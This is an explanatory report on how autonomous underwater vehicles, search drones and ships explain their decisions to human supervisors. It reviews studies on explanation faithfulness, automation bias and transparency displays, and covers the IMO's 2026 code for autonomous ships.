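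### Language models that explain missions

In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) tried a more flexible method. They gave a language model a question and a list of the vehicle's current states, and had it write the explanation directly. In one example, a user asks why a vessel called Alpha is returning when it could continue its survey. The answer is that Alpha's return state is active, which happens once it has visited all its survey points or received a command to return.

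The researchers fine-tuned three existing models, each with seven billion parameters, by training them further on examples of the task. The data came from three kinds of simulated mission: a surface vessel surveying among obstacles, an underwater vehicle circling until it received orders to survey, and two vehicles patrolling without colliding. The models learned to imitate 8,051 explanations that a larger language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, had written from the vehicle data and the researchers' instructions.

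The answers to "what if?" questions have the weakest basis. GPT-3.5-Turbo received a changed state and predicted what the vehicle would do, but the researchers do not report checking its predictions by running the simulator with the same change.

Fine-tuning mainly changed the style. For the best model, Mistral-7B, a standard measure of word overlap with the training explanations rose from 0.19 to 0.52. Its "semantic accuracy", meant to show whether it reported details such as speed and heading correctly, stayed at 98%.

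That 98% also overstates how accurate the explanations are, because the formula counts every ordinary word as correct. If a 40-word explanation contains eight details about the vessel and two are wrong, its semantic accuracy is 38/40, or 95%. The researchers' stricter measure, the share of details that match the vehicle data, would be 75%. Mistral scored 88% on that measure, again before and after fine-tuning. Neither score measures whether the stated cause is the real one.

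### What 21 participants understood and preferred

The researchers tested the explanations on 21 people from the robotics industry and academia, most of whom knew autonomous vehicles well. Participants watched videos of simulated missions with each of the three kinds of explanation and answered multiple-choice questions about the events. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about 33% of answers right.

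| Correct answers about | Causal | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel's internal state | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Positions and surroundings | 47% | 78% | 77% |
| Reasons for decisions | 100% | 76% | 55% |
| All questions | 76% | 70% | 60% |

Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's ability to perceive events, because all three overall scores were well above 33%. But nobody watched the videos without explanations. Participants could see the vessel on the screen, and most already knew how such vehicles behave, so they might have scored well above 33% anyway.

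The ranking of the three kinds of explanation is also uncertain. The percentages fit 48 correct answers out of 63 for causal, 44 out of 63 for contrastive and 37 out of 62 for counterfactual. The four-answer difference between the top two could easily be due to chance.

The test also favoured causal explanations, which were captions that directly gave the reason for the vessel's behaviour. Counterfactual explanations are less useful for questions about what is happening now. In a fairer test, participants would predict what the vessel would do if, for example, an operator cancelled its return.

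In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would ask a household robot. The questions participants rated most important were about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it makes sure its actions are correct. "Why" questions ranked second to last. Vessel operators may have different priorities, but a supervisor deciding whether to leave a vehicle unattended also needs to know how it will handle difficult situations.

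In a second test, participants chose the explanation that best conveyed the vessel's state. They chose templates written by experts in 70% of cases and the language model's version in 15%, and otherwise chose all or none. However, two of the three explanations were templates, so random picks would have been templates 67% of the time, compared with 82% when participants chose a single explanation. Participants probably did prefer the templates, but less strongly than the 70% and 15% figures suggest. They were also judging clarity and informativeness, which are separate from faithfulness.

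### Giving the language model less to decide

In the doctoral thesis *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, Gavriilidis (2025) brought together the surrogate and language-model work and reported that both approximated the autonomy satisfactorily. Several other recent systems use one method to find the reason and a language model only to put it into words.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate, a decision tree, to imitate agents in a simulated search and rescue task. They let the tree choose the actions for part of the training data, so it also learned about situations that its own mistakes led to. This helps fill the gaps in ordinary logs. They then gave the tests along the tree's decision path to a language model, GPT-4, which wrote the explanation.

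In ambiguous situations where the agent was exploring, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 18 of 20 cases from the tree's path, but in only one of 20 from examples of the agent's past behaviour. GPT-4 did better with the examples when an agent that put rescue first was pursuing a short-term goal, making 15 correct predictions compared with eight from the path. Human participants also predicted the agent's actions better with the tree-based explanations, although Zhang and colleagues found that laypeople had trouble spotting invented facts.

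If the vendor does open its software, a surrogate may be unnecessary. Many robots run on behaviour trees, which are branching programs that repeatedly check conditions and start actions. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, turn the tree itself into a model of causes and effects. To answer "why A and not B?", their program changes earlier conditions, one by one or in combination, until the result would have been B. In their example, a robot ends a memory exercise because the user's frustration is 0.8, but would have repeated the sequence if the frustration had been 0.7 or lower.

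They tested the method by changing one condition in a simulation, asking why the robot now behaved differently, and checking whether the explanations included that condition. The explanations included it in all 883 cases where the behaviour changed. Two language models given the same information named the right condition in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, and sometimes cited variables that did not exist.

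The comparison exaggerates the difference. The causal method listed every reason it found, up to 37 for one question, whereas in half of the tests the language models could give only one. The language models were also small, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and much weaker than the best models of 2026. The perfect score also depends on the robot behaving deterministically and the engineers having described its surroundings correctly, and a vessel in currents with unreliable sensors may not meet either condition. Still, the test varies one cause at a time, which the evaluations of Gavriilidis's surrogate did not do.

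### Combining several explainers

Robots often consist of several programs, and a method that explains one well may not suit another. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives a home-assistance robot five explainers, one each for planning, navigation, speech, asking people for help and recommending pizza. When a user asks a question, a selector checks whether one of the robot's skills or its plan has failed. If so, it chooses the matching explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read logs, the help explainer uses the causal method for behaviour trees, and the pizza explainer fits a surrogate model.

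The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked route or a robot still plugged into its charger, and generated 180 explanations with each method:

| | HEXAR | One language model reads all logs | All five explainers, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the root cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included a false claim | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the cause with no false claim | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.7 s | 7.9 s | 10.1 s |

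Explanations that combined all five explainers usually included the cause but also contained errors. When the robot could not move because it was charging, the combined explanation included that cause, but also a false claim that the robot's plan had left out a trip to the kitchen. A supervisor could then spend time checking a plan that was fine.

HEXAR's selector chose the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the remaining case, the planner had left out a step, but the selector chose the navigation explainer, which reported that it did not have enough information. This was better than giving a false reason confidently. Three of the researchers judged the explanations without knowing which method produced them, but the study did not test whether users understood the robot better. The 180 explanations also came from only 20 kinds of situation, which the researchers had set up with known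 causes, while faults at sea may have several causes or one that nobody anticipated.

In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026), of NATO's marine research centre in Italy, propose using language models to help operators interpret an underwater vehicle's logs, but not to control the vehicle. They see fault diagnosis as the most promising use. During one mission, an instrument's software might restart, the acoustic link might weaken, and the vehicle might briefly lose the sonar signal it uses to measure its speed over the seabed. An operator could cope with any one of these problems, but when all three occur, the operator has to work out which came first and whether it caused the others. A language model could put the events in order and rank the possible causes for the operator to check.

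It could also run on board and choose which information is most worth sending over a slow link. That would save bandwidth, but a wrong choice could leave out the evidence an operator needs to question the diagnosis. Celi and colleagues present no experiment, but they suggest judging such systems by how quickly operators find a fault, how heavy their workload is and how well the system supports their decisions.

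## DroneResponse: explaining several search drones at once

Search drones usually have a far better link than underwater vehicles. They can stream nearly live video by radio, so a supervisor can check whether a drone has really found somebody. But one person can properly watch only one stream at a time. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame built DroneResponse for emergency services. It sends the supervisor an explanation whenever a drone changes its own flight, and several drones may do so within seconds of each other.

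In their 2021 study, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that people seemed to follow two drones better when the explanations were short. Many also accepted false reports. The researchers partly blamed the explanations for this, but their experiment could not show whether people would have done better without them.

### What the drones decide and report

Each drone carries a camera, GPS and a laser rangefinder, and runs image-recognition software on board. Four kinds of incident change its flight:

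- If it detects mist, rain or snow, it flies lower and slower so that its camera can still pick out a person.
- If it detects a person with enough confidence, it stops searching and follows them.
- If its battery runs low or it loses its signal, it returns to its launch point or lands at the nearest pad.
- If a no-fly zone blocks its route, it plans another or asks for help. The researchers had only mocked up this feature.

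The supervisor sees a map with each drone in its own colour, beside a panel of status boxes and video streams. In the first version, each event's name appeared next to the drone on the map. A larger box elsewhere on the screen showed the drone's action, the reason for it, and the resulting changes in speed and altitude. The supervisor could acknowledge the behaviour, configure it or suspend it. The drone did not wait for an answer, so the supervisor was on the loop.

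### Four design changes

Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of this version. When several events happened at once, 83% of them could not understand or check them all. The researchers then made four changes.

They put the relevant video frames inside the explanation box so that the supervisor did not have to find the right stream. When the drone's confidence was above a set threshold, they hid the explanation box and used a coloured border around the drone's status box to show that it was acting by itself. A short label beside the drone on the map now paired the event with the action, such as mist with flying lower and slower. If a drone needed someone to take over, its status changed from "Active" to "Needs Human Control" and a controller icon blinked.

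Grouping the evidence saves time, but the supervisor then sees only the frames the system selects. If the software mistakes a rock for a person in one of those frames, the supervisor may well make the same mistake, whereas ten seconds of live video might show that the object never moves. Some participants in the later study looked at the pictures in the box instead of the stream.

### What viewers of the recorded missions understood

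For the main study, the researchers recorded five simulated missions of about 90 seconds each. They hired crowd workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, showed each worker one mission, and analysed the responses of 78. Seven specialists, including pilots and drone developers, watched all five missions. The recording froze after an explanation, and viewers described what was going on. The workers also answered questions about the weather, the drones' speed and altitude, and whether the drones had acted reasonably.

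| Mission | Mission state judged correctly (workers) | Median workload score |
|---|---|---|
| One drone follows a "person" who is not there | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly detects mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| False mist and a real person, brief explanations | 39.5% | 86 |
| False mist and a real person, detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
| A mechanical failure and a change of route, both real | 49% | 74 |

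In the two missions with false mist and a real person, 64% of workers understood both drones' actions from the brief explanations and 48% from the detailed ones. If the 78 workers were spread evenly, about 16 people saw each mission, and the gap is two or three people, which could easily be due to chance. The comments support the researchers' view that viewers had too much to read. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast, and 19 of the 22 such comments came from the three missions with two events. The researchers also discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant. Some may have come from people who did not understand what they saw, in which case the true rates of understanding were lower.

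Brief explanations did not reduce the workload, which was 86 with them and 84.5 with detailed ones. The workload was lower in the mission with the mechanical failure, which also had two events but did not require viewers to check the video. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang infer that moving between the map and the video streams accounts for a large part of the workload.

Checking also fell sharply when there was a second event. In the two missions with a single event, 81% and 83% of workers looked at the video or said they wanted to. When mist and a person were reported together, only about 20% looked at both drones' streams. One worker instead checked that two drones on crossing paths were at different altitudes, which was sensible but left the mist report unverified.

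Workers recalled about four details correctly on average, however many events there were, so the researchers recommend limiting explanations to four critical pieces of information. Two drones with one event and one action each would reach that limit.

### Did the explanations make automation bias worse?

Five of the seven specialists accepted the false detection of a person. The workers' score in that mission was just over a third of their score when a single drone was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations "exacerbated the issue of automation bias".

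Every mission included an explanation, however, so these results can't be compared with results from a mission without one. Someone who saw the drone circling a shape on the ground, with no text, might have made the same mistake. The two single-drone missions also set different problems, as viewers had to decide whether a small object was a person in one and whether the air was misty in the other. Of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video, ten came from the false-person mission and one from the mist mission. Many workers may have looked at the evidence and been unable to make it out.

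The 23% is an average over several questions, so it is also not the share of workers who spotted the error. One wrong belief about the person could make more than one answer wrong. In the same mission, 87.5% of workers knew that the drone had started tracking. The explanation covered what the drone was doing, but most workers still could not tell that it was following nobody.

Workers scored lower with more explanation in the two false-mist missions, which come closest to a fair comparison. This result is consistent with the researchers' claim, but equally consistent with information overload.

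A proper test would use four versions of one mission, with the person present or absent and the explanation shown or hidden. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on a very different task in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Their 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in several of the Australian control-station experiments, the extra information did not noticeably help people find mistakes.

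Explanations may also do harm by replacing checking. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The documents behind each verdict were one click away. Among participants given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. Explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts, but participants had up to five minutes for each claim, whereas a supervisor with two drones reporting at once has seconds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra effort, as finding the right video stream does.

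Testing crowd workers may also make the problem look worse than it is, since they are paid by the task and have no stake in a rescue. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The DroneResponse specialists were mostly wrong about the false person too, but they were watching recordings and could not intervene.

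### Why a convincing reason can be worthless as evidence

Suppose that, of every 100 times a search drone reports a person, 40 reports are true and 60 are caused by rocks, branches or deer. These figures are invented. Each report comes with the same explanation: "Person detected, switching to tracking." The explanation accompanies every true report and every false one, so by Bayes' rule the probability that there is a person is

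(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

That is the same as it was before the supervisor read the message. The explanation can be faithful, since the software did detect a person and did switch to tracking for that reason. But it gives no evidence about whether the detection was right, because the drone would send the same message either way.

Now suppose the supervisor looks at the live video and sees the shape move. If that happens in 80% of true detections and 10% of false ones, the probability becomes

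(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84.

If the shape stays still, the probability falls to about 0.13. The video is useful because what it shows depends on whether the report is true. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues more generally that explanations help a person decide only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. An explanation can do this indirectly by telling the supervisor which stream to open and what to look for. It can also include a detail that the supervisor can check against outside knowledge. For example, "person in a red jacket" is much more useful if the missing walker's family has said what colour the jacket was.

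People treat worthless cues as evidence. In some versions of the used-car experiment, participants could see separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants still followed the advice more when they saw that the assessments agreed. Showing the separate assessments reduced the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

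Collecting extra evidence takes time, even when a drone does it without a supervisor. In the simulated searches of *AeroBelief* (2026), a rule that confirmed a target after a single positive observation produced false confirmations in 1,314 of 4,320 tasks. A stricter rule that required two positive observations and a minimum probability reduced this to 29, but raised the average number of observations from about 18 to 26. The reduction in false confirmations might be smaller on a real mission, because a rock that looks like a person from one angle may look like one again in the next frame.

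### When a drone is confident and wrong

Hiding the detailed box for confident decisions is a reasonable way to save a supervisor's attention, provided the drone is more accurate when it is more confident. Suppose 80 of 100 detections are above the confidence threshold and 5% of those are wrong, while 20 are below it and 40% of those are wrong. The supervisor then gets detailed evidence for only 20 detections, which include eight of the 12 errors. The other four errors appear without a box, and its absence suggests there is nothing to check.

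The rule works much less well in conditions that are new to the software. If unusual light raised the error rate among confident detections to 20%, 16 errors would have no box and still only eight would have one. The drone cannot correct for this because, by assumption, it has not detected that its confidence is too high. People also tend to follow confident advice. Warren and colleagues made their AI's high-certainty and low-certainty verdicts equally accurate, but participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

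In one DroneResponse mission, the researchers scripted a drone to be highly confident about mist that did not exist, so viewers saw only the brief label. Two of the seven specialists noticed the error. One specialist thought the weather reports were not very important and could be confusing as alerts.

A false mist report can be costly, though. If a drone drops from 40 metres to 15, its camera covers a strip 37.5% as wide. If it also halves its speed, it searches

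0.375 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

of its former area each minute. A drone that wrongly detected mist at the start of a flight could leave four-fifths of its sector unsearched, while its status box showed it working normally.

Restoring the detail alone might not have helped. When the same two events came with full explanations, five of the seven specialists confirmed that the person was real but were unsure about the other event. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend ranking explanations by the possible consequences of an action as well as by uncertainty. That would draw the supervisor's attention to a high-confidence decision with potentially serious consequences, if the designers had recognised those consequences. Comparing drones' reports might also help. If one drone reports mist and another 100 metres away reports clear air, the disagreement is worth showing to the supervisor, whatever the drones' confidence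 levels.

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes a search simulator from Bar-Ilan University in Israel that uses confidence in nearly the opposite way. When a drone detects a person with high confidence, it stops and waits for the operator to approve the target. When confidence is lower, it scans the area again and sends an alert that expires if the operator is busy. The researchers required approval because detection software of this kind mistakes rocks and tree limbs for people. This puts a person in the loop for high-confidence errors, but every high-confidence detection holds up a drone, and a low-confidence alert about a real victim can expire before anyone looks at it.

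### Deciding when a drone must ask

The Notre Dame group's later work focuses more on which decisions a drone may make alone than on how explanations are worded. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a framework the group was adding to DroneResponse. When a drone finds a possible clue, such as a hat or a backpack, a language model assesses whether it is relevant and what it implies for the search. A separate statistical model keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching waterways.

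In one published example, searching the region around the last known position has a probability of 65% and searching waterways has 12%. Because one strategy clearly dominates, a drone may act alone within it but needs permission to switch to another. If a drone then finds the missing child's red hat in a lake, CAIRN updates the waterways strategy as

new probability = (1 + γ) × old / (1 + γ × old),

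where γ is the strength of the clue. With γ at 0.8, the value that Cleland-Huang and colleagues calculate for a highly relevant hat, 12% rises to about 20%. The regional search falls to about 59% and still dominates, so the drone has to ask. When several strategies are about equally likely, a drone may switch between them by itself and only has to notify the supervisor.

The supervisor is therefore in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. The drones have more freedom when the model is less certain, presumably because switching between near-equal strategies doesn't go against an established plan. But a supervisor who knows the valley might have the most to contribute at that point, and would receive only a notification. As in the earlier design, a confident mistake also gets little scrutiny, because drones working within a wrong but dominant strategy need no approval. They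 do, however, have to refer a clue that points elsewhere to a person before acting on it.

Other limits on the drones do not depend on the model's assessments. If the detour is short, a drone can inspect a blurry red object in a tree without asking permission, but it has to defer a long detour. Separate language-model "advocates" flag safety, legal and ethical concerns, and fixed limits on altitude, range and battery reserve apply whatever the models recommend.

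Supervisors can open the reason for a decision at any time, so they don't have to read every one. However, the quality of the reasons depends on the language model. When a model was asked twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one, it answered no once, because of the colour, and yes once, because the bicycle suggested an accident "despite differences". Either answer would look sensible to a supervisor who saw only that one.

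Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation, where each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds. At that rate, five stages would take two and a half to nearly four minutes. The researchers did not test whether supervisors made better decisions with CAIRN.

### Larger fleets

Two simultaneous events were enough to cause trouble in the 2021 study, and newer systems are designed for much larger fleets. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six experienced pilots supervise simulated building inspections through a mixed-reality headset that showed the drones above a miniature city. Unlike the DroneResponse viewers, the pilots could take over a drone or change its route. The researchers paused each seven-minute mission three times to ask them questions.

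| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss came between five and ten drones, and it affected the pilots' knowledge of individual drones much more than their knowledge of the mission. With 15 drones, the pilots mostly left them alone until something went wrong. The 15 drones still covered about 480 points, compared with about 200 for five drones. There were only 532 points in total, so the larger fleet may have covered fewer points per drone partly because it was running out of points to cover. The exact figures are uncertain with six pilots, but the change in strategy matters because a supervisor who responds only to alerts will never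 open the explanation from a drone that is confidently wrong and has raised no alert.

Stronger alerts would not solve this. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) found that novices supervising three or six robots tended to fixate on explicit warnings. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, a position paper by Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026), warns that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term while reducing the supervisor's awareness of the whole operation. In an early version of the Bar-Ilan simulator, operators felt so pressed to answer the drones' alerts that they often missed advice in a separate tab. Barr and colleagues then put the alerts and advice in one list, in different colours.

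Touch cues could move some of the load away from the screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch cues, with or without visual ones, improved situation awareness over visual cues alone without adding workload, but participants rated their own awareness. Two of the pilots in the *FleetScape* study suggested supervising drones in groups, for instance by building. In a search, one message saying that six drones have slowed down for mist would be much quicker to read than six separate messages, but it could hide an error by one of the drones.

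Commanding a drone fleet is getting easier more quickly than checking what it reports. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) lets a person start a multi-drone search with one sentence, and the drones located the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions. Its developers have not yet run their planned user study of how well operators detect errors.

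## Autonomous ships: showing navigators why the ship will turn

The supervisor of a cargo ship in open water, working from a control centre ashore, often has ten minutes or more before a mistake leads to a collision, while the supervisor of a search drone may have only seconds to check a report. Ships also follow written rules on which vessel must turn, so a display can show which rule the ship is applying as well as what it will do.

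In the main experiment on such displays, navigators understood an autonomous ship better when they could see more of how it reached its decisions, but seeing its reasoning slowed them down. It measured how well they read the display and did not test whether they would have stopped a wrong turn.

### One crossing, worked through

A collision-avoidance system repeats four steps. It detects other vessels with radar, cameras and AIS, a radio system ships use to broadcast their identity, position and speed. It predicts how close each vessel will come. It applies the international collision regulations (COLREG) to determine which vessel must give way. Then it chooses a change of course or speed.

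Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autonomous freighter is heading north at 12 knots, or 12 nautical miles an hour. A motor vessel four miles to the east and four miles to the north is heading west at the same speed. The time until the two are closest is

t = −(r · v) / |v|²,

where r is the other vessel's position relative to the freighter, (4, 4), and v is its relative velocity, (−12, −12). The result is 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes. By then both vessels will have reached the same point, so they will collide unless one of them acts.

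When two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must give way and should avoid passing in front. The freighter must therefore give way. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, it will pass behind the other vessel and come no closer than about 1.5 miles. Waiting ten minutes to make the same turn reduces that distance to 0.7 miles, and waiting 13 minutes reduces it to about half a mile. Real margins would be smaller, because a loaded ship takes time to respond to its rudder.

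A display can show the result of each step, and each result gives the supervisor a chance to catch a different error:

| Step | What the display shows | An error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Every tracked vessel and the state of each sensor | A yacht is on the camera picture but not on the list |
| Predict | Closest approach: 0 miles in 20 minutes | The system has the wrong speed for the other vessel |
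| Apply the rules | "Crossing, motor vessel, give way" | The other vessel is a trawler with its nets out |
| Choose | Planned track, 30 degrees to starboard | The turn leads into shallow water or a third ship's path |

Labelling the trawler correctly matters most when it is on the freighter's port (left-hand) side. The freighter would normally hold its course and let a motor vessel on that side give way, but it must keep clear of a vessel that is fishing. If the system labels the trawler as an ordinary motor vessel, both vessels may hold their course.

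A wrong speed can be harder to notice. If the system had the other vessel's speed as 15 knots instead of 12, it would predict a closest approach of 0.6 miles. With a safety limit of half a mile, it would plan no turn, even though the vessels were on course to collide in 20 minutes. A display that showed only the decision would look the same as it would on an empty sea. If it also showed "15 knots, passing at 0.6 miles", the supervisor would have figures to check, but no alarm would prompt them to do so.

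A supervisor might also ask why the freighter is turning instead of slowing down. A useful answer would be that slowing to 9 knots would leave only 0.8 miles. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) applies contrastive explanations of this kind to supervised ships.

### What navigators need to see first

In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) designed a display that adds this information to a radar screen in layers. The first layer shows the ship's decision. It draws the planned track for the next three six-minute steps, marks whether the ship is set to give way, and lists its current and next actions.

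The second layer adds the analysis. The vessel on a collision course appears in red, and another that affects the manoeuvre appears in orange. Short labels give the types of vessel and encounter, and a ring around the ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre. The third layer adds the input data, including sensor status and an identifier for every vessel.

The layers appear in the reverse order of the system's own processing. The researchers reason that a supervisor first wants to know whether the ship can avoid the collision, and will look at the reasons and the data only if necessary. This order saves reading time, but a supervisor could miss the error in the wrong-speed example, because it is in the data and the decision shown first gives no reason to check it. The order is a plausible starting point, but the researchers had not tested it.

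Even the first layer can reveal a questionable decision. In the published example, two ships are meeting head-on and the autonomous one plans to turn 12 degrees to starboard. COLREG calls for course changes large enough for the other vessel to notice easily, so a navigator might well ask whether 12 degrees is enough.

The content of the layers came from work with navigators. The dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* includes five studies, one of which used observations on board and interviews with 11 navigators to identify the tasks involved in avoiding collisions. The researchers concluded that a supervisor needs to see how the system processes information, because its actions alone are not enough to judge it. They listed the information that would be useful but did not establish how much of it to show, or when. They expected that showing all of it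 at once would probably overload the supervisor.

### What 34 navigators understood

The group first built 70 traffic situations in a simulator to test the layers. These included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and some situations with no risk of collision. In simple situations the ship could turn in any direction, while in complex ones obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres. Two independent navigators checked the set for realism over a day and a half.

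In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what the system was showing them. The 16 situations had two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and how long the navigators took to understand what the system had decided and planned to do.

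More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload, but they took longer to comprehend the ship's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. The dissertation summarises these results as effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on workload, which could wrongly suggest that the navigators performed better all round.

Complex traffic raised the navigators' workload and slowed them down, whatever the display showed. It also lowered their situation awareness, except at the second of Endsley's three levels, comprehension, where transparency cancelled out the effect. When the display showed enough of the system's reasoning, the navigators understood it about as well in difficult traffic as in easy traffic. This is encouraging, because a supervisor is more likely to need the reasons when obstacles limit the ship's options.

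Understanding a plan is only part of supervising it. In workshops to test the displays, the researchers asked navigators how the system would solve each encounter, not how they would solve it themselves. A navigator can read "12 degrees to starboard" correctly without judging whether the turn is wise. Testing intervention would require including bad manoeuvres in the system's plans, letting the traffic move and recording whether the navigator took over while there was still room to manoeuvre. The 70 situations also left out bad weather, technical failures and conflicts with two ships at once, which are among the more likely reasons for needing a supervisor.

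The researchers advise care in time-critical uses. In the freighter example, an extra 30 seconds of reading would reduce the 1.5-mile margin by about 0.04 miles. In a harbour, where ships pass close together, the same 30 seconds could be most of the time available.

One way to avoid that drawback is to explain the system before the voyage. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. In their first experiment, when participants were told beforehand which features of the task the aid used, they followed its advice more and performed better. As in the control-station experiments, though, they may have performed better only because they accepted more good advice.

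### Steering from shore and watching from shore

An operator ashore can either steer the ship in real time (remote control) or stay on the loop while the ship navigates by itself (remote supervision). *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) draws on 100 studies to describe how an operator moves from one to the other.

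After an alarm, the system has a set time to recover by finding its own solution. If it finds one, it presents the solution with an explanation, and the operator judges how reliable it is before accepting or overriding it. If it finds none, the operator makes a plan. The operator then consults a group leader and carries out the chosen plan, and the sequence repeats until the problem is over.

The review lists five ways this can turn out. The last column applies the do-nothing test:

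| What happens | What the operator does | Position of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the problem and proposes a solution | Approves it | In the loop |
| The system detects the problem and proposes a solution | Rejects it and acts manually | In the loop, then remote control |
| The system detects the problem but has no solution | Acts manually | Remote control |
| Only the operator detects the problem | Acts manually | On the loop, then remote control |
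| Nobody detects the problem | Nothing | On the loop, without effect |

Explanations of a proposed manoeuvre can help only in the first two cases. When the system has missed a vessel, it has no manoeuvre to explain, and the operator needs the radar and camera pictures instead. Those pictures also affect decisions. In one simulator test that the review describes, an operator with a camera view as well as radar data chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply.

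The review doesn't make clear whether the ship waits for an answer, as the first two rows assume. It refers to an "approved" proposal, which implies waiting, but also to the operator's choice to "override" one, which could mean that the ship goes ahead. Waiting is not a safe default at sea, because the ship keeps moving. In the freighter example, if recovery took five minutes, and reading and consulting took another three, a 30-degree turn would leave 0.9 miles instead of 1.5.

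Operators can make mistakes in the move to manual control by taking over unnecessarily, too late or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also warn that operators ashore lose "ship sense", the feel of the vessel's motion and the view from the bridge.

Supervising several ships makes a late takeover more likely. The review mentions a proposal for one operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. Six inspections would fill the hour, and each ship could go 50 minutes without one. The freighter in the example would collide in 20 minutes, so the arrangement is safe only if the ships reliably alert the operator when they need help.

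### What the international code asks of remote operators

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* applies from 1 July 2026 to cargo ships covered by the main international safety convention, but not to warships. The code is not mandatory, and it uses "should" in its provisions for ships and operators.

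Under the code, remote operators should be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions as appropriate and override it. They should always be prepared to take over and have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first. They need qualifications at least equal to the existing international standards for seafarers, plus training in remote operation. Every ship should have one human master responsible for it at any time. The master may work ashore only if nobody is on board.

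Under the code, the navigation system should not be able to use or change the voyage plan without the master's approval, which puts the master in the loop. The provisions on avoiding collisions do not require this approval, so a ship may turn by itself while people supervise on the loop. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. If the connection fails or becomes too poor, the ship should, when necessary, enter a "fallback state", which is planned in advance and avoids harm to people and other ships.

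The code also requires software to be explainable "for all decision-making processes", though it describes this mainly as ensuring that "relevant personnel" understand the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. As with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, good documentation might be enough, even if the system never showed the navigator on watch the reason for a particular turn. The provisions on alerts are more concrete. An alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do, and the display should show its cause on request. For a turn that raises no alert, the navigation system should make its analysis accessible "as necessary", which leaves much for the designer to decide.

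Ships should keep records detailed enough to reconstruct their operations, including any automated decisions, for at least 30 days. These records could help investigators check an explanation after an accident. They could also supply some of the internal data that researchers lacked when they built surrogate models of survey vessels.

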